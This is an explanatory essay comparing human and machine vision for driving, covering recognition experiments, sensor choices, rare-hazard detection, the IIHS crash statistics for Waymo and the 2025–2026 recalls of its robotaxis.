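A lorry lying on its side is a familiar object in an unfamiliar pose. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and machines recognise such objects. They pictured 3D models of 51 kinds of object upright and at odd angles against a blank background, and asked observers to choose between two names for each. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise. People also took the test without a time limit, averaging two seconds per image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

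| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The rotation barely affected how well people did when they had enough time. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks, which perform the same fixed calculation however long an image stays on the screen.

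Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. First, Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and networks tend to share mistakes. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80 per cent, still well short of people. Second, besides having more time, people in the untimed test had already seen the same images briefly, and they could see both names while they looked, so they could check each one against the picture.

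When people were limited to 40 milliseconds, they scored almost the same as the networks but failed on different images. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people identified it correctly. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade because the outlines are similar, but the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body. Time pressure can therefore lower people's scores to the networks' level without making people see images the way networks do.

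Gemini's result casts doubt on the idea that only human-like deliberation can solve the problem. Gemini may have compared the names with the image much as people did, or its training may have included more objects at odd angles. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google has not published the training data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Going over the image again

The brain uses extra time partly to process the image again. A feedforward network passes information through its layers once, from image to label. The brain also has connections that run backwards and sideways, an arrangement neuroscientists call recurrence, so later stages can alter the activity of earlier ones.

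Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for the effects of recurrent processing in the timing of brain activity. They showed 1,320 images for a tenth of a second each to 88 people and two macaque monkeys, and compared their answers with those of AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 of the images, and both did well on another 149. The researchers recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in object recognition, to estimate when the brain activity first contained enough information to identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. This typically took 115 milliseconds for the images on which both did well and 145 milliseconds for those on which the monkeys did much better.

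The neurons started responding to both sets at the same time, so the 30-millisecond delay arose after the signal had reached them. A burst of visual noise immediately after the image impaired performance more on the harder set, unless the image had already been visible for about a quarter of a second. Both results fit the idea that hard images need recurrence. But Kar and colleagues did not switch off the recurrent connections, so their evidence for what caused the delay is indirect.

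Networks can also do the extra processing with more layers instead of recurrence. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers solved many of the images that AlexNet had failed on, and they predicted the late brain activity better. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, compared a recurrent network with a feedforward one that had enough extra layers to perform as many steps. The two were about equally robust to damaged images. The number of processing steps probably matters more than whether the same neurons carry them out. Reusing neurons does save space, which is limited inside the skull.

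A delay of 30 milliseconds cannot account for the two seconds that people spent on objects in unusual poses. A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels less than a metre in 30 milliseconds and 60 metres in two seconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people also use the time to gather more evidence and move their eyes over the object.

### Sharp in the middle, coarse at the edges

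Only the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision, and it covers an area of the scene about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. Outside it, the light-sensitive cells for detailed vision and the nerve cells that carry their signals quickly become sparser, so the eyes move several times a second to bring things of interest to the centre. A driver who glimpses a dark shape at the edge of the road can look at it to see whether it is a bear or a rubbish bin, but while she does, she sees everything else less well.

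The computer scientist John Tsotsos argued in 1990 that any viewer with limited resources must select what to process. A viewer that doesn't know what to look for, and treats every possible group of image elements as a candidate object, has 2^n groups to check in an image with n elements. Ten elements give 1,024 groups, and a hundred give about 10^30, which is too many for any brain or computer to check. If the viewer knows the target, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the image. Tsotsos concluded that the brain makes vision manageable by attending to part of the scene, working from coarse summaries to fine detail, and using what it already knows.

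The mathematics is sound, but it concerns the worst case, and regularities in real images make the search easier. A trained network also doesn't check groups one by one. The argument shows that every viewer needs shortcuts, but it doesn't show that machines and people need the same ones.

Machines do face a version of the problem. The recognition networks in many of these experiments take images only 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 degrees of the road ahead, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about one pixel across. With a camera that has 3,840 pixels across the same view, the pedestrian would be 18 pixels across, but the full frame has about 165 times as many pixels to process. Engineers can process the whole frame at low resolution and selected parts at high resolution, much as the eye does.

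### Steering and braking by sight

Driving also depends on visual information that doesn't require recognising anything. As a car moves, the image of the world streams outward from the point it is heading towards, a pattern called optic flow. When the driver's gaze is fixed, the centre of the pattern shows the direction of travel. But drivers look where they want to go, and moving their eyes to follow a bend shifts the pattern on the retina. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* (2024), a review of research on human steering, concludes that people combine optic flow with gaze direction. The task is easier for a self-driving car because its cameras are fixed in place and it can measure its own steering angle and speed.

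Looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches, warns of a collision. An object of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of about θ = w/d. If the gap closes at a steady speed v, the angle grows at the rate θ′ = wv/d². Dividing one by the other gives

θ/θ′ = d/v

which is the time left before impact. The width has cancelled out, so the viewer doesn't need to know how big the object is, how far away it is or what it is. A driver doing 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry 90 metres ahead has three seconds, and the image would give the same answer for a sofa.

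This helps explain how people can react to things they have never met on a road. One pathway in the brain processes position and movement while another identifies objects, so a person may raise a hand against a flying object before knowing what it is. But looming is less useful as a warning at long distances, because people don't notice growth below a certain rate. Since θ′ is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, the lorry's image grows only a quarter as fast at 180 metres as at 90.

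Software can also calculate looming from successive camera frames, but according to *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, it is harder to combine looming with recognition quickly enough. In a narrow street a car may have to pass within centimetres of a plant tub, but it must not pass that close to a child's buggy, which might look like a low dark object sticking out in front of a pedestrian. Cyclists are difficult because their outlines change, some tow trailers, and they can appear suddenly from behind other vehicles. Human drivers have trouble with cyclists too, and often hit them after looking in their direction without noticing them.

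### What a child has seen

People may recognise distorted images well only because they have seen so many over a lifetime. If so, young children should be much worse at this than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. The children saw each image for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 pictures to identify it. Some images had random black and white pixels, and others had warped outlines.

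The youngest group, aged four to six, made more mistakes than adults, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Many of the children's errors came from a few categories. They recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults, but were nearly as good as adults at recognising aeroplanes. They seemed to make more mistakes because they knew fewer kinds of object, not because their vision was less robust. They also coped with distortion better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

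To compare experience, Huber and colleagues multiplied children's waking hours by how often their eyes come to rest on something. If each pause counts as a new image, a 13- to 15-year-old has seen about 779 million images. The network that came closest to this age group, with about 65 per cent correct on the more heavily distorted images, had processed 7.2 billion during training, roughly ten times as many. Two pauses in the same room show much the same thing, so the count surely overestimates the child's experience. If the child saw one new image a second, the network would have processed 25 or 30 times as many.

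Comparisons of how much data networks and children need depend heavily on what counts as an image. One network trained on 14 million photographs used data about as efficiently as a child if repeated showings of the same photograph weren't counted. Unlike the network, a child sees the same few cups and chairs from many angles, watches them move, and chooses where to look. Counting images also leaves out evolution, which shaped her visual system before she saw anything.

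The study is good evidence that people don't need billions of images, or many years of distorted ones, to become robust, but it doesn't identify what children have instead. The difference in data efficiency matters most in the long tail of rare events, where engineers may have two recordings of an event or none. Huge training sets helped models overtake people on LAION-C, but engineers can't collect such sets for events that have happened only once.

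### Networks with a child's eyesight

Comparing children with networks can't isolate a cause, because the two differ in so many ways. Researchers can come closer to isolating one by changing a single thing about a network's training. Jang and Tong trained eight network designs on clear photographs, then trained new copies on a mixture of clear and blurred ones. In the version with the strongest blur, four-fifths of the training images were blurred to some degree, to imitate the coarser vision away from the fovea.

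Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. Networks trained with strong blur became much better at recognising blurred images and images with random noise, which they had never trained on. This goes against the 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. Blur training also made the networks rely more on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, they chose shape more than 60 per cent of the time, still far less often than people do.

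But training on strongly blurred images gave no useful protection against fog, frost, snow or low contrast, which are among the conditions a car is most likely to meet. Blur removes fine detail and leaves large differences between light and dark, whereas fog weakens those differences as well, so a network that has learned to work without fine detail may still depend on contrast.

That may be why another study got a larger effect from contrast. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, altered training images to follow the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25. The images gradually became sharper and more colourful, and faint contrasts became visible. An ordinary network chose shape over texture 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 41 per cent when only sharpness developed, 73 per cent when only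 contrast did, and 85 per cent when all three did. Shuffling the stages weakened the effect, so their order seems to matter.

The treated networks also did better at finding abstract shapes hidden in scenes. The most shape-reliant version found 36 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary network and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far larger model. A more moderate version lost about four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but a milder one gained two points and still chose shape 70 per cent of the time.

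Not every experiment has worked so well. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that blur training helped networks recognise blurred objects but did little or nothing to improve how they processed overall shape. Moving from blurred to sharp images during training also brought little benefit, although the study varied only the blur.

These experiments establish that training a network on poorer visual input can make it more robust, but not whether such input does the same for people. Lu and colleagues point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an object fit together even after surgery. Those children missed far more than a stage of blurred sight, so their difficulties show that early vision matters without showing that its blurriness is useful.

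### Thinking at 30 metres per second

A car's computer has to finish processing a scene before the scene changes. At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 metres during every 100 milliseconds of processing, and 30 metres in a full second. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 900/16, or about 56 metres, to stop. When an obstacle comes into view 70 metres ahead, a car that starts to brake after 100 milliseconds stops with 11 metres to spare, but one that starts after a second has only 40 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 58 km/h.

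Power is limited too. An electric car that uses 15 kWh per 100 km and averages 30 km/h in a city draws 4.5 kW. A computer that drew another kilowatt would cut its range by nearly a fifth, and the car would also have to get rid of the heat. (A human brain runs on about 20 watts.)

For models that reason in language, memory speed is often the tighter limit. They write one word or piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip normally has to read every number in the model. If a model has 7 billion numbers of one byte each and the chip reads 280 billion bytes a second, each piece takes at least 25 milliseconds. A 40-piece explanation, about two short sentences, takes at least a second. Engineers can shorten the text, shrink the model or fit faster memory, but a smaller model may retain less information about rare scenes, and faster memory is more expensive and uses more power.

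Yu and colleagues describe the conflict between slow reasoning and control within milliseconds as fundamental and unresolved, but it has eased. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its Alpamayo-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before producing a path, ran in a test car with a delay of 99 milliseconds. A car at motorway speed travels only about 3 metres in that time. However, the figure is the company's own, and a model has to keep its reasoning short to respond that quickly.

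The alternative is to run a fast network and a slow model side by side. The fast network runs many times a second to keep the car in its lane and away from obstacles, while the slow model interprets odd scenes and adjusts the plan when it finishes. In December 2025 Waymo described a system like this, in which one part combines sensor data for quick reactions and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle.

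How much the delay matters depends on the kind of novelty. A car waiting at a red light can spend a second or two interpreting a police officer's gestures with almost no downside. A sofa in the lane requires a fast reaction but little reasoning, since the car should avoid it whatever it is. The difficult cases require both fast reactions and more reasoning. If something pale blows across a motorway, the car has to decide quickly whether it's a plastic bag, which it can drive through, or a sheet of metal. The car can slow down to allow more time for the slower model to run, as long as nobody is close behind.

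### Whether cameras are enough

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that cars need only cameras and good software, because people drive with eyes and a brain. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Human driving shows that visible light carries enough information to drive about as well as people do, given a brain to interpret it. But it doesn't show that a car's cameras and computer can extract the same information, or that driving as well as people do is good enough.

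The cameras themselves compare quite well with eyes. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things visible in one view. Makers of car cameras commonly quote 120 to 140 decibels, or between a million and ten million to one. The eye's range is far smaller at any one moment, although it can adapt to a wider range over time. A camera with 3,840 pixels spread over 120 degrees has 32 per degree, about half as many as it would need to match the fovea's sharpness. With the same pixels spread over 30 degrees, it has 128 per degree, which is better than the fovea. A car can carry several cameras of each kind and cover every direction at once.

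A driver can do more than a fixed camera to improve a bad view. She can lower the sun visor, lean sideways to see past a pillar, or look again at something ambiguous. When sun or mud obscures a fixed camera's lens, the system has to rely on neighbouring cameras. US regulators have investigated how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility. The largest human advantage is probably the top-down reasoning that Cummings describes, which a machine would not gain by copying the eye.

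Radar and lidar work in the dark and measure things that eyes and cameras have to infer. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and calculates distance from the time they take to return, which is about two-thirds of a microsecond for an object 100 metres away. People judge distance much less precisely, and their ability to do so by comparing the views from their two eyes falls off rapidly beyond about 10 metres, according to *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog far better than light does, and the change in their frequency shows how fast an object is approaching.

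Using lidar alongside cameras helps greatly in some novel scenes. A camera system may not recognise an overturned trailer at night, but a lidar will still detect a solid surface in the lane without having to identify the object. The sensors also tend to fail for different reasons. If cameras and lidar each missed one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. The benefit is smaller in practice because thick fog or heavy rain degrades both sensors, so their misses are partly related.

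Musk rightly objects that when sensors disagree, the car's software has to choose which to rely on. Radar has low resolution and can confuse a metal sign above the road with a stationary car, and a vehicle that brakes for such echoes may be hit from behind. But disagreement is also a useful warning that something may be wrong while there is still time to slow down. A car with only cameras gets no such warning when they all miss the same trailer. Stronger objections to the extra sensors are their cost, though it has been falling, and that they do little for scenes that are hard to interpret rather than hard to detect. Lidar can measure the position of a police officer's arm to within a few centimetres, but the software still has to work out whether she is waving the car on.

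## How drivers and driverless cars handle rare road events

Most of what drivers see calls for no response. They may go weeks without having to brake hard, and long stretches without trouble make them worse at noticing it when it comes. Driverless cars don't have this problem, but their record over the past year shows other weaknesses with rare events.

### Hazards that people miss because they are rare

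Psychologists first found the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets, in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested whether it also applies to driving. Sixteen licensed drivers watched real dashboard camera clips, each lasting a third of a second and ending just before the driver who filmed it reacted. They pressed one key if they saw a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly, and another if they didn't. After each answer, they learned whether it was right.

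In one session, half of the clips contained a hazard. In the other, only 20 of 500 (4 per cent) did. People missed hazards more than twice as often in the session with fewer hazards.

The effect remained when Kosovicheva and colleagues let another group change their answers, in case people who had pressed the same key hundreds of times pressed it again by mistake. It grew as hazards became rarer, down to 1 per cent of clips, and warning people about it beforehand made no difference.

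The likely cause is a change in what people are willing to call a hazard, not in how well they see. Suppose each clip gives a driver an impression of danger, x, which varies around 0 for safe clips and around 2 for hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She reports a hazard whenever x is above a threshold, c. If a share p of the clips are hazardous, she makes the fewest mistakes overall by setting

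c = 1 + ½·ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the clips are hazardous, c is 1 and she misses 16 per cent of the hazards. When 4 per cent are, c rises to about 2.6 and she misses 72 per cent, even though she sees just as well as before. (These numbers are illustrative, not the experiment's.)

This threshold treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is K times as bad, the best threshold is

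c = 1 + ½·ln((1 − p)/(K·p))

When K is 24 and p is 4 per cent, c returns to 1. On a road, missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking needlessly, so a driver who weighed the consequences correctly would stay alert to rare hazards. People in the experiment faced no penalty for missing one, which may exaggerate the effect. The effect also shrank when they stopped getting feedback on whether their answers were right.

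*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) examined whether rarity also makes people miss very dangerous hazards. Song and Wolfe had 48 other drivers rate how dangerous each clip looked, then reanalysed the original answers. Even in the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, people missed at least twice as many when hazards were rare, an increase of 12 percentage points, compared with 32 for the least dangerous quarter. When people could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter fell to 6 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Some of those misses were therefore probably slips of the finger, although Song and Wolfe point out that a driver who hits the wrong pedal may have no time to correct it.

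Drivers usually have more than a third of a second to spot something on the road. Kosovicheva and colleagues build on a simulator experiment in which 40 drivers watched for buses and motorcycles, one common and the other rare. The drivers missed very few of either, because the vehicles could be in view for up to half a minute, but they noticed the rare kind later. Almost all the traffic lights on the route were green, and four of the 40 drivers failed to stop at the first red one.

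People may also react faster when they expect a hazard. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning sound just as a hazard appeared took 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. These figures come from two experiments that also differed in other ways, so how often hazards appeared may not explain the whole gap.

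The effect helps to explain crashes that investigators describe as "looked but failed to see". Typically, a driver at a junction looks towards an oncoming motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. She is checking for cars and stops looking when she finds none. Motorcycles are also small and easy to overlook. Car drivers who also ride motorcycles have fewer of these crashes, which suggests that expectation matters, though they may be more careful for other reasons.

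These findings only partly weaken the case for a human driver, because the experiments used rare but familiar hazards and tested only whether people noticed them. Cummings and others who defend human judgement are mostly concerned with what people do after noticing something strange, though drivers can't apply that judgement to a hazard they don't notice.

Software can have a similar bias, because a network trained to make as few mistakes as possible on data with few hazards will lean towards reporting none. Engineers can correct this by giving missed hazards more weight in training, or by lowering the threshold for reporting a hazard afterwards, and the setting won't drift during a long, dull journey. Either correction causes more false alarms, which in a car can mean braking for a shadow.

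### Driving tests made of rare scenes

A fair comparison of people and machines would need a large collection of rare road scenes. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from Motional's driving logs. They cut the logs into 30-second clips, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera footage. Human experts checked every clip that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82 per cent of them. The finished set has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, each centred on a moment when the vehicle had to make a decision.

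A clip qualified only if something unusual made the vehicle change what it was doing, for example by braking, giving way or changing lanes. This rule excludes harmless oddities, such as a man in a costume on the pavement, but it may also exclude the most serious failures. If a car drove into a closed lane without slowing down, its behaviour wouldn't change, so the clip might never be chosen.

The test asks a model for the vehicle's path over the next five seconds and scores it with

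score = N·D·(0.3·E + 0.2·C + 0.5·H)

N is for avoiding collisions that would be the vehicle's fault, D for staying on the drivable part of the road, E for progress along the route, C for comfort, and H for similarity to the vehicle's recorded path. Because N and D multiply everything else, a path that causes a crash gets little or no credit for being smooth.

The best model, which Huang and colleagues built, scored 73 out of 100. Four existing models scored between 50 and 59. A version of Nvidia's Alpamayo scored lowest, and it was the only one of the four not trained on these clips.

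The model scored about 96 on both N and D, but only 62 on H. With a perfect H, its total would have been about 90 instead of 73, so it lost most of its points for driving differently from the recording. Sometimes that's a mistake, but often there is more than one safe way past an obstacle, so a score of 73 doesn't mean that the model would crash in a quarter of the scenes.

The comparison of models includes no people. A human score would be hard to interpret because the recorded path gets the maximum score for H by definition. Other road users repeat what they did in the recording, so if the model brakes earlier, the car behind doesn't react. The test therefore can't show whether the model would recover from a mistake or cause a new one.

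The test is more useful for comparing ways of training. One version of the model, trained on NAVSIM, a driving dataset that doesn't focus on rare scenes, scored 53. The same design scored 65 after training on the rare clips, though differences in the cameras may explain some of the gap. Limiting roadworks to a fifth of the training clips lowered the best model's score from 73 to 68. This may mean varied roadworks are especially valuable for training, but the limit also left the model with fewer clips.

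Training the model on explanations of what to do and why raised its score from 65 to 73. A model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar one that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. These results are some evidence that the benefit of language comes mainly from training. If so, a car can have that benefit without the delay.

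Waymo released a smaller long-tail set in 2025, with about 22 hours of driving by Huang and colleagues' count, compared with about 105 in their own set. Its scoring method compares a model's path with several alternatives graded by human raters. A sensible manoeuvre can score well even if the original driver did something else, which makes this a fairer test of judgement than similarity to a single recording. But the raters had time to study each scene, so their grades don't show how well a driver would have coped at the wheel.

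### What the crash statistics show

Fleet records allow a comparison with human drivers, but only for crashes. In late 2025 Waymo claimed that its cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer causing serious injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Rivers reports that by autumn 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

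The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study compares crashes of Waymo cars operating without a driver in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and people drove about 222 billion. Crash rates are per million miles.

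| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure means little because it is based on two crashes. For all four cities combined, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes.

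The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to tell the federal government about even minor scrapes, whereas people report fewer than half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent, and counted every "maybe" as a crash, which biases the comparison against the machines. These judgements are subjective, but other researchers have got similar results with different methods.

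The roads that people and Waymo's cars drive on are harder to match. The comparison leaves out freeways for both, since Waymo's cars weren't using them without a driver at the time. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have spent more of their time on slow streets, and nobody has published the mileage figures needed to correct for this.

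Some of the detailed results are weaker than the overall result. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own claim, but 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants who could be injured. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but there were only three, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher.

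The figures for human drivers also include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and cites these lapses as part of the reason. The study therefore doesn't show that the cars drive better than someone who is sober and paying attention. The average driver is still a reasonable standard for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because robotaxis would replace some average driving.

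Accident totals that don't account for mileage can make driverless cars seem to be getting more dangerous when they aren't. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company had more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that the rate per mile was falling.

### A year of recalls

The IIHS figures end in December 2024. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 and has since issued several recalls, nearly all for unusual situations. These recalls change the cars' software and usually don't take them off the road. The table shows whether each failure seems to have been in seeing what was there, interpreting what it meant, or choosing what to do. It relies on what Waymo told the federal regulator where that is known.

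| When | What the cars did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Passed stopped school buses in Austin | Probably interpreting or choosing |
| April 2026 | Slowed down for floodwater, then drove into it | Choosing, or judging the depth |
| April and May 2026 | Entered closed freeway ramps and lanes | Recognising the closure, choosing, or both |
| May 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Interpreting |
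| October and November 2026 | Entered more closed freeway lanes | Not yet known |
| November 2026 | Tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | Probably interpreting |

Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some had illegally passed school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes, including one while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. BGR reported that at least five happened after Waymo told the district that new software had fixed the problem. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the recall was about "appropriately slowing and stopping", which suggests that the cars could detect the buses but didn't respond correctly. In at least one case, a remote assistant also gave a wrong answer.

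School buses are familiar, but the rule for them is unusual because a driver must stop even when the bus isn't in her way, and sometimes when it's on the other side of the road. Waymo said it had fixed its cars' violations of this rule and that the cars had become better than people at following it. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the federal regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

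The car that drove into floodwater in April had already detected the water, so seeing was not the problem there either. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because of flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The federal notice gives two possible reasons why the cars drove into freeway closures. Some may have failed to recognise the roadworks, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car might, for example, detect the cones but still drive between them to avoid a merging lorry. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six cases in Phoenix and seven near San Francisco. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police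 in the distance. If his account is right, the roadworks were obvious to a passenger.

Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It resumed freeway rides in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, and extended them to Austin in September. More cars entered closed lanes in October. In early November, three cars entered closed roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to get past a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280.

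In a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, so that workers can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the patrol car before the police blocked the way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls meeting his first traffic break soon after moving to California. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. This is one driver's recollection, but it is a good example of what Cummings calls expertise, since Hogan worked out a safe response from what police usually want.

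California then banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and corrections by Waymo. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. Eight days later, the company filed two more recalls, which together seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo has no permanent fix.

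The other concerns police hand signals. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but other traffic then blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) dates the crash to 8 May and says the car moved forward because the junction looked clear, then hit a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. The car had detected the officer and interpreted his signal correctly, but it wrongly behaved as if the instruction had ended when he disappeared from view, which few human drivers would do. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

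Most of these failures were therefore not failures of eyesight. The closures and the traffic break required the cars to understand what other people were trying to do. By contrast, a January crash near a school in Santa Monica called for quick braking for a clear danger, which machines should do well. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The child had minor injuries. Waymo estimates that an attentive person would have hit the child at a higher speed, but federal investigators are still looking at the crash.

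Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into floods and roadworks, so these incidents don't prove that people do better in such situations. To compare people with Waymo's cars, we would need to know how often each makes these mistakes per stopped bus or closed lane encountered. The incidents do show that a fleet with a low crash rate can repeat a mistake after its operator has tried to correct it.

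### How a good average can hide a weakness

The crash statistics and the recalls may seem to contradict each other, but both can be accurate. Suppose that people have 10 crashes per million miles. A machine has only 2 per million on ordinary miles, but 1,000 per million on the one mile in 10,000 that is novel. Its average is

0.9999 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 2.1

The machine looks almost five times as safe as people overall, even though it crashes 500 times as often on novel miles as on ordinary ones. If people had, say, 50 crashes per million novel miles, the machine would be 20 times as dangerous as a person in the situations its defenders and critics disagree about. Its average would reach the human rate of 10 crashes per million miles only if it had about 80,000 crashes per million novel miles, or one every 12 or 13 novel miles.

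A larger study wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In 50 million miles, this machine would have about 105 crashes, of which only five would be on novel miles. Researchers would find the problem only if they sorted the crashes by how unusual the scene was and knew how many novel miles the cars had driven. IIHS could not even get Waymo's mileage broken down by speed limit.

Someone choosing a taxi today might reasonably ignore all this, because the average already includes the novel miles and the machine is much safer overall. But the average is a poor guide if the mix of miles changes. If the same machine moves to roads where one mile in 100 is novel, its rate rises to about 12 per million, and human drivers become safer than the machine. Waymo made a similar change when it took its cars onto freeways, where closures and traffic breaks involve high speeds and workers on foot. No one could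 have predicted from a safety record on city streets how the cars would handle those conditions.

Crash rates also exclude failures that happen not to cause a crash. The eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November would add nothing to a count of crashes, but they don't show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of eleven in a row without one. California's regulator acted on the incursions without waiting for someone to be hit, which was reasonable because so short a record without collisions proves little.

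### When every car makes the same mistake

Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently. A tired driver may miss the sign for a closed lane that the next driver notices. Cars with the same software tend to succeed or fail together because they interpret the same signs and cones in the same way.

Suppose that a confusing road closure has a 5 per cent chance of misleading any one driver. If three people approach it and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three drive in is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that three driverless cars approach, all running the same software, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the closure has a layout this software always misreads. The chance that all three drive in is then 1 in 20. The expected number of incursions is the same, but the driverless cars' incursions come in groups. A road crew can perhaps cope with one stray car and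 then put out more cones, but it may not have time if others follow.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Two Waymos that reach the same closure a minute apart meet different traffic and perhaps different lighting, so one may go in and the other may not. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, since drivers often follow the car in front into the wrong lane. Even so, the three Waymo entries into the closure near Burlingame look much more like a shared fault than three unrelated mistakes. CBS News describes a single incident involving three cars, while Engadget says the cars entered on separate occasions. In either case, the first car's mistake was a good predictor of what the others would do.

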